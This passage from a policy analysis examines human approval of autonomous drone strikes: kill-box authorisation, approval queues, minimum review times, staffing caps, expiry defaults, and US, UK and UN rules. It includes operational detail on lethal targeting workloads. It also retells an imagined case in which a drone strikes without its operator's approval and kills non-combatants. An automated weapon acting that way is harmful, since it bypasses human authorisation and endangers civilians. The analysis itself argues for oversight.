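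The drone could also do its own checks. Deptula (2023), in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that software is free of the stress and time pressure that distort human decisions, and that uncrewed aircraft can watch an area for longer. A drone that detects a car next to a tank has more recent information than the commander who authorised the box. It could wait if its software recognises the car and has instructions to hold fire. Software may be good at recognising cars on an open road, but a camera can't detect civilians inside a building.

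Some proposals keep human approval for strikes near sensitive places. The retired US general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan suggest such a rule in their Foreign Affairs article, republished by QOSHE as *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026). Drones could attack armoured vehicles in a set corridor by themselves but would need human confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school. A tank at 40 km/h would take about 90 seconds to drive straight through such a zone. If the approver were busy, the drone could often wait until the tank came out, so a missed request would do little harm. Waiting would be more dangerous if the tank stopped beside the school and started firing.

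The safest option is to use the weapons only in places that are very likely to stay empty. Work describes CAPTOR, a US deep-water mine from 1979 that listened for enemy submarines and released a torpedo at them. There were no civilians under water, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. An authorisation there could last a long time without becoming much more dangerous.

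Approving a whole kill box is harder on land. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search a kill box of 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for missile launchers. It tested successfully, but defence leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong targets, especially over larger areas or longer missions. Its search area was only slightly more than twice the size of one box in the example. Recognition software has improved enormously since then, but civilians may still be in the area.

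### Reclassifying boxes also forms a queue

Every safeguard that keeps an authorisation up to date takes somebody's time. Suppose the commander needs five minutes to reclassify a box by looking at new images, asking where the patrols are and hearing from the legal adviser. Five minutes is short for a box with several villages. If requests would otherwise arrive every two minutes and take 20 seconds each, the two workloads compare as follows.

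| Arrangement | Time needed per box | Utilisation with four boxes | Boxes that fill all the commander's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-strike approval, a request every 2 minutes | 17% | 67% | 6 |
| Per-strike approval, a request every 8 minutes | 4% | 17% | 24 |
| Box authorisation, renewed every 2 hours | 4% | 17% | 24 |
| Box authorisation, renewed every 30 minutes | 17% | 67% | 6 |
| Box authorisation, renewed every 15 minutes | 33% | 133% | 3 |

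Authorising a busy box for 30 minutes takes the commander five minutes, the same as reviewing the 15 strike requests that would otherwise arrive in that half hour, at 20 seconds each. In a quieter box, with a request every eight minutes, the authorisation has to last two hours to break even. Authorising the box saves time only when there are many targets or when information about the box goes out of date slowly. If the commander wanted to renew every box within the 14 minutes that a car takes to cross one, even three boxes would be too many, because renewing them would take 15 minutes.

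Even when the workload is the same, approving a box can allow better decisions, because five uninterrupted minutes are better for consulting a lawyer than 15 separate glances. Staff can also spread the renewals evenly so that they don't coincide. Box authorisation handles bursts of targets much better too. In the earlier example, nine of 12 simultaneous requests expired while the approver worked through the rest. On an empty plain, drones with a box authorisation could attack all 12 tanks at once. But this saves time by dropping the individual checks, so no human would look at any of those targets.

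Renewals can also come in bursts. A large attack may send civilians onto the roads in all four boxes, and the commander would have to close and reclassify all of them. If each box takes five minutes, the last would be ready after 20 minutes.

Reclassifying the boxes could take even longer if the drones fall back to asking for approval. Requests from four closed boxes would take up two thirds of the commander's time, so the first reclassification would take 15 minutes instead of five. The work would speed up as each box reopened, but reopening all four would take about 39 minutes. If the drones held fire instead, the commander could finish sooner, but no strikes would take place in the closed boxes during the attack.

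Cell size involves a similar trade-off. A hospital in one corner of a kill box would lower the ceiling for the whole box, so it makes sense to divide it. But splitting the box into nine gives the commander nine classifications to keep up to date, and a car can cross each cell in under five minutes. Carey argues that commanders can choose a level of detail that people can review properly. This is an advantage over approval requests, whose number depends partly on the enemy, but larger cells are more likely to mix empty fields with villages.

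Carey also expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells in real time, and would welcome maps drafted by software as long as people still make the decisions. Such maps could shorten each review considerably. But a commander who receives 36 suggested classifications every 15 minutes has 25 seconds to decide whether to accept each one.

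## Rules and designs that give the approver enough time

Authorising a kill box as a whole suits an empty plain, but where the box contains farms and villages, a commander may still want a human to approve each strike. That person needs enough time to review each one properly. A law can set a minimum time for each decision. A headquarters can also limit how many requests reach one approver and change the order and form in which they arrive.

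### A minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in 2026 that the US Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the strike. Commanders could require a longer delay where many civilians live nearby or the type of target is easy to misidentify. The rule would also shift the burden of justification to any force that wanted to take the human out of a strike.

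The minimum would cover strikes on people and on platforms such as vehicles and boats, but not the interception of incoming munitions. Trophy and Iron Fist, for example, protect armoured vehicles by destroying rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds, so nobody could approve each shot. For strikes that the minimum does cover, an operational commander could waive it when the mission required, as long as Congress received notice. The group compares this with the notice Congress already gets of cyber operations and covert action.

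ARI takes the figure from the middle of a three-to-seven-second range drawn from studies of drivers. For an upper limit, it cites research on combat identification in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse. But those delays left people with old information rather than giving them ten seconds to study fresh information, so the finding supports up-to-date displays more than it supports short reviews.

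ARI's main historical example is also doubtful. It says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds before the missile hit the British Tornado in 2003, while the British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still shot down a friendly aircraft. The group accepts that time is not enough by itself. Operators also need training, a display that shows the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

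A minimum of five seconds per request still permits 720 approvals an hour, the traffic of 24 kill boxes in the queue example. If, as before, 2% of requests are wrong, and a five-second review catches half of those, about seven wrong strikes an hour would get through while complying with the law. The minimum prevents extreme haste in a single decision but does very little about the queue.

It would be better to start the five seconds when the approver opens the request than when the drone sends its recommendation. With four boxes, about 60% of requests would wait more than five seconds before anyone opened them. If the clock started with the recommendation, the approver could lawfully approve those requests at a glance. It would also be better to run the clock for only one request at a time. Otherwise someone could open ten requests together, wait five seconds and approve them all.

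A longer minimum review time would limit the queue indirectly. At 20 seconds per strike, one person could approve at most 180 strikes an hour. But the approver would have to spend 20 seconds even on a lone tank on an empty road, which would leave less time for a harder case, such as a launcher beside a farmhouse.

### A cap on boxes or requests

A headquarters can limit the queue by capping the number of boxes per approver. Under the earlier assumptions, including ten seconds for each switch between boxes, three boxes keep the approver busy 67% of the time and four boxes 92%. The cap would have to be three to stay below the 70% threshold from the missile study.

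If each box produced a request only every eight minutes, the same calculation would allow 11 boxes. Hardly anyone could keep the villages and patrols of 11 boxes in mind, so the ten seconds assumed for switching between boxes would probably be far too short. It seems sensible to cap both boxes and requests. A cap on boxes alone has to suit the busiest hour, which makes it too strict for the rest of the day. A cap on requests, say 90 an hour, allows more boxes when there is less fighting but doesn't limit how many places a person has to remember.

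Neither cap helps much when 12 requests arrive at once. The headquarters then has to limit how many are waiting at any moment. As in the earlier burst, an approver can start only three reviews in time, so the software should immediately pass a fourth request to somebody else.

The queue calculations and the simulations with drones and missiles both show people falling behind as their load grows, which is fairly good evidence that some cap is necessary. The evidence for any particular number is much weaker. The 70% threshold comes from people who redirected missiles in flight and didn't have to work out whether a farmhouse was empty.

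### More approvers

The table shows how adding approvers would affect the four boxes, under the same assumptions. The last column gives the number of reviews that would start within 40 seconds in the earlier burst of 12 simultaneous requests, three from each box, if each approver stays in one box.

| Arrangement | Time each approver is busy | Average wait before review | Reviews started in time in a burst |
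|---|---|---|---|
| One approver for all four boxes | 92% | Nearly 4 minutes | 3 of 12 |
| Two approvers with two boxes each | 42% | 15 seconds | 6 of 12 |
| Two approvers who share all four boxes | 46% | 6 seconds | 6 of 12 |
| Four approvers with one box each | 17% | 4 seconds | 12 of 12 |

For ordinary traffic, adding a second approver makes by far the largest difference. Requests wait less time when the two approvers share all the boxes than when they divide them, because whoever is free can take the next request. But both then have to know all four boxes, and both have to be told when headquarters adds a no-fire area at 07:20. An attack across the whole front requires one approver for each box.

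Four approvers would each be idle more than 80% of the time, which is expensive and carries risks. Lena Trabucco, who writes on AI and international law for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that people struggle to stay vigilant both when a system does little for long periods and when it is too fast for them. An approver with a single box could use the idle time to study it, for instance by asking the operator to look for signs of life at each farm before any request comes in. This would make later reviews quicker and better.

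The easiest way to add approvers is probably to use the four operators already at the consoles. They know their kill boxes, but they also steer the drones, and a commander may not trust a junior operator to weigh civilian harm. As a compromise, they could refuse any request but approve only simple ones, such as a strike on a tank with no buildings nearby. No public experiment appears to have compared these arrangements for strikes, so the case for them depends on the calculation and its assumptions.

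### Opening times and sorting

Staggered opening times spread out the rush of requests that can follow when drones enter a new area. Suppose each of four boxes contains six parked vehicles that the drones find in the first ten minutes. If all four boxes open at 06:00, the approver gets 24 requests and needs 11 minutes to handle them, including the time spent switching between boxes. If the boxes open ten minutes apart, each new one adds only two minutes of work to that from the boxes already open. Staggered closing times would also prevent requests from several boxes from expiring at the same moment.

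Staggering the boxes' opening times does not give the approver more time if the enemy attacks at 07:30, when all the boxes are open, and it leaves some ground uncovered for the first half hour. There is little evidence that staggering works, and the most relevant is the experiment with moving dots.

Reviewing the requests with the least time left first can keep some from expiring, without adding people. Suppose three requests are waiting. A launcher beside a farmhouse needs 110 seconds of review and has four minutes left. A tank on an empty road needs ten seconds and has one minute left, while a lorry with rocket tubes needs 20 seconds and has 45 seconds left. If the approver starts with the launcher, time runs out on the other two. The approver can finish all three reviews in time, in a total of 140 seconds, by taking the lorry first, then the tank and then the launcher.

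Ordering requests by strike window and difficulty only works if the software can estimate both. If the camera missed people in a yard, the software could rate the request as easy and move it to the front, where the approver would spend ten seconds on it. Sorting by civilian risk may be more useful for assigning approvers than for ordering requests. Requests near buildings could go to an experienced approver with a legal adviser and a longer minimum time, while another approver handled requests on the open road.

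The radar experiment by Kaza and colleagues, in which software chose which objects to refer to people, somewhat supports this idea. But approvers shouldn't have to manage the list, because they could lose track of the drones, as some people did in the four-drone simulation.

### Displays that show each box's rules

A screen that showed each Patriot battery's mode beside the tactical director's order might have prevented the loss of the F/A-18 in April 2003. For kill boxes, a similar screen could open with every request and show the box's closing time, the fires it permits, its no-fire areas and the last known position of any patrol. Since staff track many of these details by hand, the screen should also show when they last updated each one.

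Even a small reduction in switching time would matter to a busy approver. If the panel cut each switch from ten seconds to five, utilisation with four boxes would fall from 92% to 79%, and the average wait would fall from nearly four minutes to less than 80 seconds. With two boxes, it would shorten the average wait by only a few seconds.

A display's wording may also affect the approver's answer. Trabucco suggests that an operator might react differently to a 95% probability that the target is an enemy than to a 5% probability that it isn't, so a panel could show both figures. But more text takes longer to read, so a map with a few marked changes is likely to be more useful than a paragraph about each request.

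Most of the evidence that better displays would help is indirect and comes from accident reports and studies of pilots. A headquarters could cheaply compare its own displays by planting wrong strike requests in an exercise.

### When no answer comes

Even with these measures, some requests will run out of time, and someone has to decide beforehand what the drone will do when that happens. Trabucco's article for the Modern War Institute opens with an imagined case. An MQ-9 Reaper drone finds enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds, and asks its operators for permission to strike. The operator is still deciding with three seconds left, and two seconds later the drone fires and kills six non-combatants.

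Trabucco uses the case to argue that people pay too much attention to the operator and too little to those who acted earlier, such as the planner who authorised the drone to strike in remote areas. This is a fair point, because somebody had evidently set up the drone to strike even if the operator did not answer. It sent an approval request but behaved like a weapon under supervised autonomy. This is dangerous because an operator who takes another second to think may believe that waiting is the cautious choice.

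A five-second delay would not have prevented the strike, because the drone fired about 14 seconds after the alert. ARI treats human approval as the normal case, but it describes its rule as a minimum window "before autonomous lethal engagement". A weapon that waited five seconds and then fired by itself could arguably comply. A law would have to require the weapon to hold fire until a person approves.

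Whether a weapon fires or holds fire when a request expires matters most when the approver is overloaded. In the queue example with four boxes, about 18 of the 120 requests an hour (15%) expire without a review. If 2% of requests are wrong, firing on all the expired ones would add a wrong strike about every three hours. With 12 boxes and 20-second reviews, about 187 requests would expire each hour, and nearly four of them would be wrong.

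These figures also support the best argument for letting the drone fire. At an error rate of 2%, holding fire gives up 49 valid targets for every wrong strike it prevents. If some of those targets are launchers about to fire on a friendly battalion, holding fire could lose more lives than it saves.

But an expired request doesn't always mean a lost target, because a drone that stays overhead can send the request again, while nobody can undo a strike. The 2% is also only an assumption. At 10%, holding fire gives up nine good targets for each wrong strike it prevents, and the commander may not know which figure applies that day. Finally, expired requests are easier to count than wrong strikes, and a commander can respond to them by adding an approver or closing a box.

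If the approver doesn't answer in time, holding fire therefore seems the better default for strikes on vehicles and people. Guns that stop incoming shells need to fire by default, and ARI's exclusions allow for this. Software could also pass an unanswered request to a second approver halfway through the countdown. The default should be the same in every box that one person covers, and the screen should show it with each request.

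### US and British rules

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The directive doesn't specify a number of minutes or square kilometres, so a headquarters sets the limits for each mission. These limits restrict each weapon but don't cap the approver's workload, which can keep growing even if every drone stays within its own kill box and hours.

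The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US officials said in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. The article uses an example to show how this can leave a commander without guidance. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for its tanks one by one. If they may not, a strike that needed one approval can generate a dozen new requests within a minute.

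The June memorandum that ordered an update of the directive calls for reliable, steerable and controllable AI, but its main purpose is faster adoption (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). Congress has so far concentrated on oversight. The defence acts for 2024 and 2025 require the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and, each year, the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. They don't set a minimum decision time or a cap on systems per person. ARI's proposal would set a figure of five seconds, but it doesn't appear to have become law.

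British policy is similarly flexible. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 statement on AI requires any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets to have human involvement suited to the context. This can be real-time supervision or limits set beforehand, so approving each strike and authorising a kill box could both qualify. The statement doesn't specify how long a decision should take or how many weapons one person may supervise.

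### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), called on states to limit the types of target, duration, area and "number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". It also called for understandable displays and measures to reduce automation bias.

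These limits resemble the ones that define a kill box. They would restrict a drone that attacks on its own, but a commander could still open 24 boxes and approve a strike every five seconds. This is because the limit on numbers covers only engagements the weapon carries out autonomously. The draft also does not cap how many systems one person supervises.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that the limits were still in the text when the experts met in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained at that meeting that the definition depends on what a system can do. A drone with a switch between "ask first" and "engage" would therefore seem to fall under the text even when set to "ask first", although US policy treats it as semi-autonomous in that mode. Türkiye put on record that the text should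 not be read as requiring constant direct human control. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting.

The Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes stricter limits on targets. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow their use against objects only if those objects are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be purely civilian again by the afternoon. A similar restriction on requests for approval would spare the approver many of the slowest cases, although the approver would still need to find out who was near the target.

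The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Brazil and six other countries had proposed such negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and that the treaty's members decide by consensus.

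States gave experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before. A limit on the number of systems per supervisor could still be added to the text by 2028, but nothing in the drafts so far suggests one.

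### The argument from enemy speed

A common objection to these measures is that a slower force may lose. The April revision of US targeting doctrine warns that faster wars and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report published by NDTV. Trabucco argues that much of the value of an autonomous weapon comes from removing slow and fallible human decisions, and that a duty to approve each strike puts them back. ARI itself accepts that five seconds would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian weapons that engage at machine speed.

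ARI replies that US forces already face delays, for instance when data reaches them late, and that Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors a few seconds to step in. This reply is weak, because a force that already loses time has even more reason to avoid further delay. ARI makes a better argument when it quotes Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, who points out that the human only has to authorise the target, not steer the weapon, and that this may take little extra time.

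A drone that flies at 100 km/h needs 108 seconds to reach a vehicle three kilometres away, so the five-second minimum would lengthen that attack by less than 5%. With one approver for four boxes, the average wait in the queue is nearly four minutes. Adding a second approver would speed up strikes far more than abolishing the minimum would.

The objection is stronger against caps and careful reviews. If the commander closes a box because the approver is too busy, the launchers in it are safe for the moment. An enemy that lets its drones attack without approval wouldn't have to close the box. It would probably destroy some launchers that the slower force would miss, but it would also waste more weapons on decoys and hit more of its own vehicles. Public evidence doesn't show which side would have the advantage overall.

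Whether faster approval helps also depends on what the enemy's speed threatens. If enemy drones are about to hit a friendly battalion, the urgent task is to shoot them down, and ARI's exclusions already cover weapons that intercept incoming munitions. Approving attacks on tanks in the northern box more quickly would do little to stop those drones. Faster approval also would not help where the enemy jams the link and no approval can get through.

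ARI's waiver would let commanders act faster in an emergency, but they would be most tempted to use it during a large attack, when they get the most requests and reviews are already shortest. Congress could narrow the waiver by requiring a separate one for each box and making it expire after, say, an hour. A headquarters could also keep two or three trained approvers in reserve for such an attack, and use the waiver only if they also fell behind.
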